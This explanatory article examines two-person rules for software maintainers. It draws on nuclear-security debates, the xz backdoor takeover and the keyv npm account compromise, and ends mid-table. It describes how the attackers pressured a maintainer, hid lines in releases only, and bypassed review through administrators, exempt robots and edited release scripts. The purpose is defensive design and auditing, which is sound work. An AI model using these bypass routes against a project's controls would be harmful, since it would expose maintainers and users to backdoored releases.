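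Sagan's example of people overcompensating for a safeguard was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The night before launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the first ring. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, initially supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold affected both rings, and the joint leaked. Sagan's explanation is contested, and other researchers have blamed pressure to launch or a culture that had come to accept such risks. But the managers did treat the second ring as a reason to launch, without considering that the cold could disable both.

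More reviewers can create the same false confidence. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, recalls that more than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. He suspects, without direct evidence, that each reviewer was less thorough because there were so many. He also points out that conscientious staff bypass controls that stop them from working, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Staff could well do the same with a rule that blocks work 36 per cent of the time.

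Bunn replied that Sagan's conclusions about shirking depended heavily on how he modelled it. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each one's effectiveness is zero. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would lower effectiveness by a percentage of its current level, such as 15 or 5 per cent. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

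| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition (Sagan) | Each loses 15% per addition (Bunn) | Each loses 5% per addition (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

All three versions show a benefit from the second guard, so the dispute over shirking is about the third guard and any added after it. Even Sagan's pessimistic model supports having a second checker.

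Bunn also thought that adding guards might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. But he also added to Sagan's concerns, warning that an organisation that expands in a hurry may rush background checks, cut training or overwork the people it already has. A software project that promotes maintainers quickly to satisfy a two-person rule could make similar mistakes.

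Ghaffarzadegan's simulation combined these ideas. It started with eight guards when ten were needed, and managers kept hiring until they felt secure. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the managers could supervise only ten guards properly. Once the force exceeded that number by 20 per cent, the average share of infiltrators rose twentyfold. Security first improved and then declined, and the managers responded to the decline by hiring more guards, which reduced security further.

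Shirking alone did not reduce security in the simulation because managers hired more guards to reach their target, but the extra hiring worsened the infiltration problem. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but it led managers to open more risky facilities until the system was vulnerable to infiltrators. Security stayed close to the target when supervision grew along with the guard force.

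The sharp rise in infiltrators came from an assumption, not from data, but the simulation does suggest that an organisation should build up its ability to vet and supervise people before it gives more of them access. Yellman thought Sagan's article overstated the pitfalls of redundancy, and that criticism seems right when a second person must approve an action. Sagan's warning applies better to extra people who can each do harm alone.

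### When the first person means harm

The hospital studies measure how well nurses catch honest mistakes, or planted errors that resemble them. A malicious insider, unlike a nurse who misreads a label, can choose whatever a colleague is most likely to overlook. Bunn notes that intelligent people are harder to protect against than natural hazards and human error, because an attacker may think of a method that the designers did not.

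In the earlier illustration, a nurse caught two-thirds of all errors but only 37.6 per cent of the hard ones. An insider who always chose something equally hard to spot would get past one checker 62 per cent of the time, and past two independent checkers 39 per cent of the time.

If either of two maintainers could act alone, the risk would be 2 per cent. Requiring both to agree cuts it to 0.01 per cent if an honest colleague always refuses a harmful request. If the colleague misses a third of them, as the nurses did with planted errors, the risk is about 0.7 per cent. If the insider makes only the kind of requests that are hard to catch, it is about 1.2 per cent. In that worst case, the rule removes less than half the risk, compared with nearly all of it when the colleague always refuses.

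An insider may also get several attempts. If a checker catches 66.3 per cent of harmful requests and always takes them for honest mistakes, an insider who tries three times has a 71 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the checker catches 88.6 per cent, the chance is still 30 per cent. Repeated attempts are riskier when a colleague asks how each mistake happened. Fear of exposure may also deter some insiders from trying at all, which a study of honest mistakes cannot measure.

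Counts of wrong doses also don't show whether a second nurse prevents theft. Many hospitals require two people to handle controlled drugs such as morphine, which staff may be tempted to steal. Westbrook's case for fewer double checks is about errors, so it would not by itself justify letting one person handle those drugs alone.

Sabotage is also far rarer than the errors in the trial, where nurses had 640 chances to find one in 1,160 doses. Cymek cites research showing that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Airports counter this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays to keep their screeners alert. Nuclear sites use mock attackers, whom Bunn values because they deliberately look for weaknesses. A software project could similarly ask a trusted person to try to get harmless but suspicious changes approved, and record how often reviewers stop them.

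## What one software maintainer can do alone

Anyone assessing how well a software project is protected against insiders should first list the points between an idea and a user's machine where one person can act unchecked. Most projects have at least five:

- Accepting a change, including one that the maintainer wrote.
- Altering the project's settings, which decide who may merge, whether anyone must approve first and who receives reports of security flaws.
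- Building the release, or writing the script that builds it.
- Publishing the release.
- Appointing another maintainer, who then gains some or all of these powers.

Beside each point, the assessor should list every account that can act there alone and what would prevent its misuse. A gap at one point can undo a check at another. For example, someone who controls the settings can often switch off a merge rule, and someone who can publish may not need to touch the source at all. The OVHcloud attacker swapped the finished files instead.

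### How xz changed hands

Many Linux systems include xz, a program that compresses files. Lasse Collin started the project in 2005 and maintained it without pay. In 2024 it emerged that his co-maintainer had planted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs what happened from 1,020 code changes, the project's mailing list and GitHub's logs. The attacker did everything on this section's list of what one maintainer can do alone, starting with the last point.

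On 29 October 2021 a contributor using the almost certainly false name Jia Tan proposed a first small improvement. Two weeks later Jia Tan was reviewing other people's code reasonably well. In May and June 2022 unfamiliar accounts began to press Collin to share the work. Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, quotes one complaint that the maintainer had "lost interest" and another that read "Why not pass on maintainership". Eight new people had appeared on a mailing list that previously had 29 active users, and six of the eight were active only in that period. Cox attributes the pressure campaign to the attacker. Przymus and Durieux also think the complainers were puppet accounts, though they found no direct links between the accounts.

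Collin gave in and appointed Jia Tan. No second person had to agree, and nobody had to verify Jia Tan's identity. Only about ten people were active in the project's chat channel, so Collin had few people to consult.

The appointment gave Jia Tan control of the project's settings. On 12 December 2022 the attacker created the project's new home on GitHub, becoming its owner and default contact. DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor*, a set of interviews with five open-source security experts, adds that the attacker replaced Collin's contact details on OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests programs for flaws. A warning about xz might then have gone to the person who caused the problem. Requiring both maintainers to approve a change of owner, and sending security reports to both, would have closed this gap.

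There was no effective check on accepting changes either. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) reports that Jia Tan merged 24 of their own pull requests without a review. The first such merge was in December 2022, ten months after Jia Tan wrote their first accepted change. GitHub can block these merges, but only if someone turns the block on. Przymus and Durieux found only eight malicious changes, all from 2024, among years of useful work on translations, documentation and maintenance.

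A reviewer might have caught some of the eight by asking awkward questions. In *A few relevant quotes*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN.net, rra (2024) thought a critical moment came when the attacker added unexplained test files. A reviewer could have asked where the files came from and how to recreate them. But rra admitted they would probably have missed the signs themselves. Another participant replied that they too had added test files that would look mysterious to outsiders. They also said that overworked maintainers cannot solve a shortage of people by doing more work.

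Jia Tan also built and published the releases. Przymus and Durieux date the first to December 2022, and Cox to early 2023. The first with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. The backdoor depended on lines in that package that were missing from the public source, so someone who had read every change on GitHub would never have seen them. Packages and source often differ for innocent reasons, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious. The project had no second person or tool to compare each package with the source and account for every difference. As rra pointed out, checking only a new maintainer's first release would not have helped, because the attacker could have waited for the second.

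Andres Freund, a Microsoft database developer from outside the project, found the backdoor after noticing that logins to his Linux machine were using more processing power than usual. He traced the problem to xz and reported it on 28 March, 33 days after the release. Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, says the harmful version was weeks away from being included in two major Linux systems, Debian and Red Hat. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

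Freund could investigate because the source was open to everyone, an advantage most workplaces with two-person rules lack. But no project can rely on a stranger investigating a slow login. Schneier believes similar operations have already succeeded elsewhere, and Cox asks how likely it is that people would catch the very first major attack by accident. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it can't be used to estimate how many such attacks there have been.

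### A spare with full powers

Whatever their motives, the accounts that pressed Collin had a good argument that a program many systems depend on should not stop because one volunteer is tired. Collin needed a backup maintainer, and Jia Tan became one. But adding a backup also widened access to xz without creating joint control, because Jia Tan could merge and publish without Collin's consent. On the earlier illustrative figures, a second maintainer who can act alone doubles the yearly risk to about 2 per cent.

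Joint control would have been hard to introduce at that moment. If every release had also needed Collin's approval, users would still have been waiting for the person they were complaining was too slow. Instead, over the next year and a half, Jia Tan, the attacker, took over most of the documentation, code review, releases and dealings with users. By 2023 xz again depended largely on one person, now Jia Tan.

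The experts whom DFRLab interviewed differed over whether to call this an insider threat. Aeva Black, who then led open-source security at CISA, preferred "social engineering attack", because Jia Tan began as an outsider and hid their intent. The usual advice about insiders is to watch for changes in a colleague's behaviour, but Jia Tan may have intended harm from the start. Christopher Robinson of Intel mostly agreed with Black, but said that the attacker became "the ultimate insider" after becoming a maintainer. Both descriptions fit at different times, since the project needed to be careful about whom it trusted before it appointed Jia Tan, and needed limits on what any maintainer could do alone after that.

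A determined organisation can afford an attack like the one on xz. Cox roughly estimates that two years of a competent engineer's time would cost less than a million dollars, and that the harmful code might have cost another million or so. He thinks the access would have been worth many times more. The xz attacker apparently already ran several identities, so requiring two approvals might have added little to the cost.

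After the discovery, GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts, so for five days neither could use their account to repair the project. Collin got his back on 2 April. A long-term contributor to xz later became its second main maintainer. This gave the project a backup again, this time someone who also had a long record of work in another Linux project.

### When the maintainer is honest

In August 2026, an attacker took over keyv without first having to do years of useful work. Keyv is a JavaScript library that stores and retrieves data for other programs, and it is downloaded about 150 million times a week. The security company Cycode says keyv's maintainer, Jared Wray, was a victim. How the attacker got into his GitHub account remains unconfirmed.

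Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, gives a timeline for the morning of 4 August, in UTC:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attacker adds harmful files directly to the main copy of keyv's source. |
| 09:35 | The project's automatic release process publishes them on npm. |
| 10:17 | Someone posts the first public alarm. |
| 10:39 | npm starts to remove harmful releases. |
| About 11:15 | The default version of keyv is safe again. |

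The harmful program stole passwords and access tokens from computers that installed it, then used them to publish itself in other people's packages. It reached 444 packages in less than four hours. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports the affected packages' combined monthly installs, which shows how many installations were exposed. Probably far fewer machines were infected, since many programs would have kept using older versions.

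Nobody had to approve the change or the release. The project had deliberately kept the choice of default version outside the source code, but the attacker also edited a release script so that a file in the source could override that choice. Users then got the harmful version by default. Keeping a setting outside the source code gives little protection if the same account can change the script that reads it.

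Automatic publishing didn't help either. npm can attach a signed record, called provenance, that shows which version of the source a release came from. The harmful keyv release had valid provenance because the project's own process built it from the project's own source, which the attacker had already changed. Marinho (2026) explains in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that provenance verifies the build but not the source.

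The two attacks therefore call for partly different controls. The table sets out how each control would probably have performed.

| Control | xz: a dishonest maintainer | keyv: a stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| A second login factor before each release | No help, because the attacker had a genuine account | Stops the release if the thief lacks the second factor |
| Checking a new maintainer's identity | Might expose the false name | No help, because Wray was genuine |
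| Comparing the release with the public source | Reveals the extra lines | No help, because the two matched |
| A second person's approval for every change | Helps if that person recognises the harm, but misses lines found only in the release | Stops the change, unless the thief can turn off the rule or control both accounts |
| A second person's approval for every release | Helps if that person examines the package | Stops the release, unless the thief controls both accounts |
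| Waiting a few days before installing a new version | Little help, because discovery took 33 days | Protects most users, because the alarm came within 43 minutes of the release |

npm had introduced a control of the first kind three months before the keyv attack. With staged publishing, as GitHub describes it, a release waits until someone approves it with a second login factor. Projects have to choose to use it. This could protect an honest maintainer who works alone, because a thief with only the GitHub account could not give the approval. It would not restrain a maintainer like Jia Tan, who could simply approve their own release.

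A second person can help in both cases, but their job is much easier when someone has stolen an account. A colleague of Wray's could have telephoned him and asked whether he had sent the change, without needing to understand the harmful files. In the xz case, Jia Tan would have said yes, and Collin would have had to find the harm himself.

### Pilots and maintainers compared

Cockpit rules rely on conditions that many software projects lack, while software projects have some advantages that airlines do not.

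| Feature | Airline pilot | Volunteer maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and licence | Known to the airline and regulator, with a licence and regular medical checks | May be known only by an account name, and needs no licence |
| Physical presence | Sits beside a colleague for most of the flight | May never meet the other maintainers |
| Shared fate | Is aboard the aircraft | May suffer no direct harm from a bad release |
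| Time to harm | Usually seconds to minutes | Half an hour from change to release for keyv, a month for xz |
| Reversibility | None after a crash | Can withdraw a release but cannot recover stolen secrets |
| Permanent record | Flight recorders, which investigators read afterwards | A history of changes, which anyone can usually read at any time |
| Pay | A salary, which may depend on staying fit to fly | Often nothing |

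Identity matters because an attacker's public record can look ordinary. Nealon compared xz with 19 other projects that supply parts of Linux systems. Of the 1,996 people who had proposed changes to them, 40 had merged their own work without review. Four of those 40, including Jia Tan, were fairly recent contributors who had started merging their own work unreviewed within two years of their first contribution. One of the other three had merged 43 unreviewed changes, compared with Jia Tan's 24, and had started after only two months. But that person had met the former maintainer face to face, and a large technology company listed them as an employee.

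A maintainer may therefore learn more about a contributor from a video call or a meeting at a conference than from another year of good contributions. Meeting someone this way wouldn't prove their good intentions, though. The Germanwings co-pilot had a licence and a known identity. Robinson told DFRLab that the background and credit checks a company might use are neither affordable nor socially acceptable among volunteer developers.

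Two pilots share a cockpit, so each can see what the other is doing and has a personal interest in checking it carefully. A code reviewer who approves a harmful change may only be embarrassed, so it is riskier to rely on a reviewer's vigilance without a rule that blocks unapproved changes. Fear of exposure may deter a maintainer with a career under their real name, but someone like Jia Tan can abandon a false name and lose little.

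Software projects can have more time for a second check than a cockpit crew does, if something delays the release. In the xz case, 33 days passed between the first malicious change and the release, so a second reviewer would have had plenty of time. The keyv attacker left only 32 minutes. A project can give itself a day or a week by making releases wait for approval, though this may also delay urgent fixes.

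Withdrawing a bad release is possible but seldom undoes all the harm. Debian reverted to an older version of xz the day the attack was discovered, and Collin then had to check almost three years of the attacker's work. In the keyv attack, eight of the first 11 harmful releases were still the default download an hour after the first public alarm, according to Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026). Removing them did not help people whose passwords the malware had already stolen. Marinho warned victims to clean their computers before cancelling a stolen GitHub token, because cancelling it would trigger another command chosen by the attacker.

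The permanent record made Collin's review possible, and unlike a flight recorder, people can inspect it before any harm occurs. But it identifies only accounts, not the people using them. The harmful keyv changes carried Wray's name but had no digital signature. Likhith regards the missing signature as a sign that the changes did not come from Wray's normal setup, but the release process did not stop them. The xz packages had personal signatures, and Cox notes that these distinguish the attacker's releases from Collin's.

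Unlike a salaried pilot, an unpaid maintainer has little to lose by admitting exhaustion, but has good reason to accept help from anyone who offers it. Cox argues that underfunding leaves projects open to takeover by people whose free help seems honest. Even the well-known OpenSSL library, which protected billions of dollars of online commerce, received only about $2,000 a year in donations before researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014.

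### Whether a reviewer is a second pilot or an inspector

Code review is more like inspecting aircraft maintenance than being a second pilot. A second pilot watches an action as it happens and may have only seconds to take over. A reviewer, like an inspector, examines finished work before anyone relies on it, and can take as long as necessary. If the project's settings require approval, the reviewer can also stop a harmful change by not approving it.

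The rules for inspectors are therefore more useful to borrow. An airline lists the jobs that need an inspection, much as an assessor lists the points where a maintainer can act alone. The inspector must also be independent, which can be hard in a small project. Collin and Jia Tan produced some of the xz changes together, so if Collin had reviewed them, he would have been judging partly his own work, as the Air Midwest inspector did.

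An aircraft inspector looks at the part that will fly, but a code reviewer usually looks at the source and not at the package that users install. Inspectors also mostly look for honest mistakes, while a code reviewer may face someone who has studied what reviewers overlook. Code review as most projects practise it is therefore a weaker safeguard than the comparison suggests, until someone also inspects the release.

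A project still needs a second maintainer, like a second pilot, who can take over when the first is ill or has lost control of an account. That person must be able to act quickly and alone, for example to withdraw a harmful release or shut out the stolen account. Stopping a release is usually much less dangerous than publishing one, so a project can let any maintainer stop a release but require two to publish it.

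## Requiring a second person for code changes and releases

Requiring two people for every release takes several controls, and their order matters. A project first has to know which accounts belong to which people. It can then protect its source code, and after that the settings that enforce the protection. Rules about publishing come next, because a release built from unprotected source could contain anything. Checks by outsiders may catch some of what the other controls miss.

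### What two-party review requires

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for protecting software on its way from authors to users. SLSA's *Source*, the part of version 1.2 that deals with source code, defines four levels:

- **Level 1:** The project keeps its code in a version control system, such as Git, which records changes.
- **Level 2:** Nobody can rewrite the history, and the hosting site issues evidence of who changed what.
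- **Level 3:** The hosting site enforces the project's own rules without a break.
- **Level 4:** Two trusted people agree to every change in a protected branch before it takes effect. A branch is a line of development, and the main copy of the source is one.

Level 4 requires two-party review. A trusted person must be a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes. One other trusted person must approve a change written by a trusted person, and two must approve a change written by an outsider. In Tidetable, the hypothetical tide library, Ines's change needs only Tomas's approval, but a correction from Wen, an outside contributor, needs approval from both Ines and Tomas.

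Approval must cover the final version of a change, so if Wen adds a line after both maintainers approve it, both must review it again. Approval also applies to only one branch. If Ines and Tomas approve an experiment in a test branch that no user sees, they must review the same code again before moving it into the main branch.

A project may permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the other packages a program uses. The robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code. SLSA's own list of threats recommends two human reviews even for changes that robots write, because an attacker who takes over an exempt robot can submit anything. This stricter advice is safer for any robot that changes code users will run.

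People working on the SLSA standard disagreed about two-party review for so long that they put off including it. According to SLSA's blog, they returned to it because it was the strongest control they had against many kinds of tampering with source code. They made it the top level so that single-maintainer projects could still reach Level 3.

According to SLSA, even Level 4 does not address collusion between two trusted people, harmful changes that look harmless, or reviewers who approve changes without reading them.

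### Turning the standard into GitHub settings

On GitHub, a project can write most of these conditions into a ruleset, a list of restrictions on chosen branches. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes the options, which are free for public projects.

| Condition | GitHub setting | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | Require a pull request and two approvals | A maintainer merges a change alone |
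| They approve the final version | Dismiss approvals when someone adds new commits | An author wins approval for harmless code, then adds harmful code |
| They approve it for this branch | Apply the ruleset to every branch that releases come from | A release includes code from an unprotected branch |
| They see everything that enters the history | Require "squash" merges, which combine a proposal into one change | A harmful step and its reversal cancel out on the reviewer's screen, but the harmful step stays in the history |
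| Nobody rewrites the record | Block forced updates to branches, and lock the tags that mark releases | Someone erases a harmful change, or points an old version number at new code |

A project can easily require too few approvals. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, so if one approval is required, a maintainer's change needs two trusted people but an outsider's change needs only one. A dishonest maintainer could therefore open a second account, propose a harmful change from it and approve it from their maintainer account. The second account would need no special rights, and nobody else would have to review the change.

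Requiring two approvals closes that gap, but a maintainer's own change then needs three people, including the author. If five maintainers are each absent 20 per cent of the time, as in the earlier illustration, an author would have too few reviewers 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent with one approval. The extra reading is probably a bigger burden than the shortage of reviewers. A project that cannot manage it should at least look through its history for outsiders' changes that only one maintainer approved.

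### What can leave the rule nominal

**Administrators.** GitHub's older system, classic branch protection, exempts administrators by default, as Kaschimer (2026) points out in *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*. A ruleset instead has a bypass list, which a project can leave empty, but anyone with administrator access can still edit or delete the ruleset. SLSA describes an administrator who removes a rule, adds a change and then restores the rule. The settings page would look normal afterwards, so the sign of failure is a gap in the log of settings changes. Under SLSA, a project that lets a control lapse must restart its record of continuous enforcement.

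**Later edits and dismissed objections.** OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could slip in dangerous code just before a merge. GitHub recommends dismissing old approvals if a project is worried about this attack. It also offers a milder option that keeps old approvals as long as someone other than the last person to edit the proposal approves it. A reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge, but if that reviewer is unavailable, any colleague who can write to the repository may dismiss the objection. Since July 2026 a ruleset can limit who may do this, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*.

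**Exempt robots.** Some tools that merge changes automatically must be exempt from review rules to work. For one of its set-ups, for example, Mergify tells projects to let it always bypass the ruleset that requires reviews. Anyone who controls such a robot can use it to get around the reviewers. Someone who controls a robot with approval rights can also propose a change as themselves and approve it as the robot.

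An AI reviewer raises the same problem. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let an approval from Copilot, its AI assistant, count towards the required number, though the option is off by default. One human and Copilot would not meet Level 4, because SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons. GitHub is stricter when Copilot writes the code. Its *Review output from Copilot* says that the approval of the person reviewing Copilot's work does not count towards the requirement, so another reviewer must approve it.

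GitHub cannot detect when one person uses two accounts, so an older version of the SLSA standard expected the project itself to keep a list matching accounts to trusted people. The list should include every robot account and the people who can control it.

**Exceptions for seemingly harmless files.** A project may waive review for documentation to save time. In an example from SLSA, an attacker disguises a program as a help file so that it enters the source without review, and the program later runs on somebody's computer.

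### Holding a release for approval

An approved source does not guarantee an honest release, so the project also needs a control at the package registry. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* announced the general release of staged publishing on 22 May 2026. The process has three steps:

1. A maintainer, or the project's automatic build, uploads the package with the command `npm stage publish`. Users cannot install it yet. This step does not require a second login factor, so a machine can do it unattended.
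2. A maintainer looks at the list of waiting versions and can download the exact package that users would receive.
3. A maintainer approves the version with a second login factor, and it becomes public. Rejecting it also takes a second factor.

npm's instructions don't require the approver to be someone other than the person who staged the package. Any maintainer with publish access may approve, so Ines could stage a release and approve it herself a minute later. One login challenge can also cover a batch of up to 100 package versions. This helps projects that publish dozens of packages together, but a maintainer in a hurry is unlikely to open all 100.

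GitHub accurately says the feature reinforces "proof of presence". An approval shows that someone with the second factor was there, but it doesn't show that two people agreed. The feature still helps against a thief who has taken over the automatic build. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* quotes a Reddit commenter who called it "a reduction in spread rate", which seems about right for an optional control.

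Staging protects a package only if the project closes the other routes. npm warns that adding staged publishing does not by itself make an account more secure, and maintainers can go on publishing directly while other versions wait in the queue. A project should make three changes:

- **Use trusted publishing.** With this feature, npm accepts releases from a named build process and issues it a short-lived credential each time, so the project doesn't have to store a long-lived token that a thief could copy.
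- **Limit that process to staging.** According to npm, set-ups created since 3 September 2026 allow staging automatically, and maintainers choose whether to allow direct publishing as well.
- **Disallow tokens for the package**, and delete any that skip the second login factor. npm aims to stop direct publishing with those tokens in January 2027, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026).

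Projects that still need a token can use one that can stage packages but not publish them. A thief could still use it to change which published version users get by default, sending them back to an old version with a known flaw.

None of this stops a maintainer with publish access from logging in with a second factor and publishing from their own computer.

### Making GitHub ask a second person

Unlike npm, GitHub can require two different people to take part in a release. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes environments, which are sets of conditions that an automatic job must meet before it runs. A project can create an environment for releases and name up to six people or teams who may approve the job. Only one of them needs to approve it, but the project can also turn on a setting that stops people from approving jobs they started themselves.

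This works only if the project gets three details right. Administrators can bypass the conditions by default, so the project has to turn that off. It should also allow releases only from the main branch, because otherwise someone could start one from a branch nobody has reviewed. Finally, a person should start each release, because if a bot starts it, a single human can approve it without breaking the rule against approving one's own job.

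The project can then name the environment in its npm settings, so that npm refuses packages from jobs that ran outside it. If an attacker edited the release script, as happened to keyv, deleting the approval step would also remove the job's right to stage a package.

An environment can also delay each job for between one minute and 30 days. A delay of a few hours gives colleagues time to notice an unexpected release, but it holds up urgent repairs for just as long.

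### Other registries

Verdaccio, a program that companies use to run their own npm-style registries, offers the separation that npm lacks. An administrator can let developers stage packages and let release managers publish them, so that developers cannot approve their own releases. Verdaccio's *Staged publishing* says that staging is "a convenience, not a control" if the same people have both permissions. The feature is experimental, and Verdaccio advises against using it in production. Release managers can also still publish alone.

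PyPI, the main Python registry, does not hold releases for approval. *PEP 694*, a draft proposal by Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin (2022), would let maintainers stage a release and preview it. Anyone with permission to upload to a project could publish any of its staged releases, including one they had staged themselves. The proposal lets a registry set a stricter policy but does not require one.

PyPI has added other protections in the meantime. It refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so a thief cannot add a harmful file to a version people already trust (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Since November, project pages have also warned users when a release's provenance is missing or has changed (PyPI, 2026). A sudden loss of provenance may mean somebody published from a personal computer.

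NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, added staged publishing in December 2026, according to *NuGet Adds Staged Publishing After Years of Patch Tuesday Release Delays* (Gooding, 2026).

| Registry | Can it hold a release for approval? | Who can approve? | Must two people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Yes, if the project chooses | Any maintainer with publish access | No |
| PyPI now | No | Nobody needs to | No |
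| PyPI under the draft proposal | Yes | Anyone who may upload to the project | No, unless PyPI adds a rule |
| Verdaccio (experimental) | Yes | Anyone with publish permission | Yes for developers who can only stage |

### Signing by several people

Joint signing, another form of threshold approval, can enforce agreement without relying on the hosting site. Each maintainer has a private key, a secret number that produces signatures nobody else can forge. Users' software, or a build process, accepts a change only if enough maintainers have signed it.

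Many projects use signatures without requiring more than one signer. Guix, a Linux distribution, keeps a list of authorised developers' keys with its source code. According to *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022), Guix's tools check that an authorised developer signed each change. This blocks changes from outsiders, but a single dishonest developer can still sign something harmful.

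The Update Framework (TUF), a design for securing software updates, adds thresholds, which set how many key holders must sign. People use its most important keys, the root keys, to decide which other keys to trust. The tool gittuf applies the same idea to Git repositories. Its root policy names the trusted key holders and how many of them must sign to change that policy (Nesbitt, 2026, *gittuf a signed log for git refs*). Each time someone updates a branch or a release tag, gittuf adds a signed entry to a log. Anyone with a copy can check whether an authorised person made the update and whether it has the required approvals.

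The check runs outside GitHub and uses keys that GitHub does not hold. An administrator who switches off a ruleset could merge a change without approval, but could not produce a colleague's signature. However, the check protects only people who run it. A project can make its release job run the check, but this won't protect npm users who download the package if somebody publishes it without using that job.

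Thresholds also need a reliable record of which rules are current. A security advisory reproduced by Mondoo describes a flaw that let an attacker with access to gittuf's log bring back an old policy. The software checked whether enough of the current root key holders had signed the policy, so an old one could pass if they had signed it when it was in force. In the advisory's example, Alice and Bob must both sign, and a later policy replaces Bob with Carol. An attacker could not restore the policy that Alice and Bob had signed, because Bob's signature no longer counted. But if the key holders had stayed the same and only tightened the rules, the attacker could have restored the looser ones.

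Joint signing suits decisions that a project makes rarely. In the earlier illustration, which required any three of five maintainers to sign, fewer than three were available 5.8 per cent of the time. That would be a nuisance for weekly releases but tolerable for changing the rules once or twice a year.

### Checks by outsiders

**Independent rebuilding** tests whether a release matches its source. Someone outside the project builds the program from the public source and compares the result with the release, byte for byte. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces identical files. Time stamps and differences between computers can change the files, so maintainers often have to make the build reproducible first.

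Rebuilding xz from the public source could have exposed the backdoor. The result would have differed from the release, though the tester would still have had to tell the malicious difference from innocent ones. Rebuilding from the release package would have produced a perfect match, because the package already contained the attacker's extra lines. Like provenance, rebuilding does not help when the attacker changes the source first, as happened to keyv.

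**Review by operating-system distributors** puts another person between the maintainer and many users. Distributors such as Debian adapt a project's release to their system and put it through test versions before most people receive it. Nobody noticed the xz backdoor while preparing the package, but the test period kept it out of the main versions long enough for Andres Freund to find it. Packages on npm usually reach developers without a similar stage.

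**Waiting periods** let users postpone new versions until other people have had time to find problems. InfoQ reports that pnpm, an alternative tool for installing npm packages, delays very new releases by default. Dependabot also has a built-in delay, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). Composer, the equivalent tool for PHP, recently added an optional one. Its users can skip the wait for security fixes, according to *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026).

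A wait of a few days would have been too short to catch the xz backdoor. Waiting also helps only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Freund found the backdoor because he was already running the new version, which he would not have been if everyone had waited a month. The registry could instead test releases before publishing them. *Pre-Pep*, a proposal on the Python discussion forum, would have the registry hold each new release for a limited time, run slow security tests and publish the release only if it passed.

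### A set-up for five maintainers

Suppose that Tidetable publishes on npm and now has five maintainers: Ines, Tomas, Wen, Asha and Joel. They could set up their controls as follows:

1. **Match accounts to people.** The five meet on a video call and list every account and robot each of them controls. Each person gets one account that can approve changes.
2. **Protect the source.** Changes to the main branch need two approvals, and new edits cancel old approvals. The bypass list is empty. Dependabot may propose changes but not merge them, and Copilot's approvals don't count.
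3. **Divide the powers.** Ines and Tomas administer GitHub but have no publish access on npm. Wen and Asha have publish access but cannot change GitHub's settings. Joel has neither power. All five receive an automatic message whenever a setting changes.
4. **Control the release job.** It runs only from the main branch, and someone other than the person who started it must approve it. Administrators cannot bypass the approval.
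5. **Inspect the package.** The job can stage a package on npm but not publish it. Wen or Asha downloads it, compares it with their own build from the public source and approves it.
6. **Let one person stop a bad release.** A separate job lets any of the five return users to the previous version by default. npm allows every trusted process to stage packages, so Wen and Asha must also check that a waiting version came from the release job.

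Dividing the powers makes up for some of what npm lacks. If Ines turned malicious, she could switch off the GitHub rules and stage a harmful package, but Wen or Asha would still have to approve it. However, Wen and Asha can each publish alone from their own computers. Assuming a 1 per cent yearly risk per person, as before, this leaves a risk of about 2 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent when any of the five can publish alone and 0.1 per cent if any two of the five had to agree. An automatic alarm for versions without provenance would quickly reveal a release published from one of their computers, but only after it was public.

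The arrangement would also leave Tidetable unable to publish about 4.3 per cent of the time, mostly because Wen and Asha were both away. Giving Joel publish access would cut that to 1.2 per cent but raise the risk to 3 per cent.

Tidetable could instead let the GitHub job publish directly and lock away the npm logins for emergencies. Wen and Asha would then lose the ability to publish alone, but Ines and Tomas would gain it, because either could switch off the approval rule. With npm's current features, the project can choose who is able to publish alone and how many people can, but it cannot easily reduce that number to zero.

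### Auditing the set-up

Minot Air Force Base had passed its inspections before the warheads went missing, so an auditor should try to break the project's rules as well as read them. The project should repeat these tests whenever a maintainer joins or leaves. Users can do part of the audit themselves, because anyone who can read a GitHub repository can also view its rulesets.

| Question | Test | Sign of failure |
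|---|---|---|
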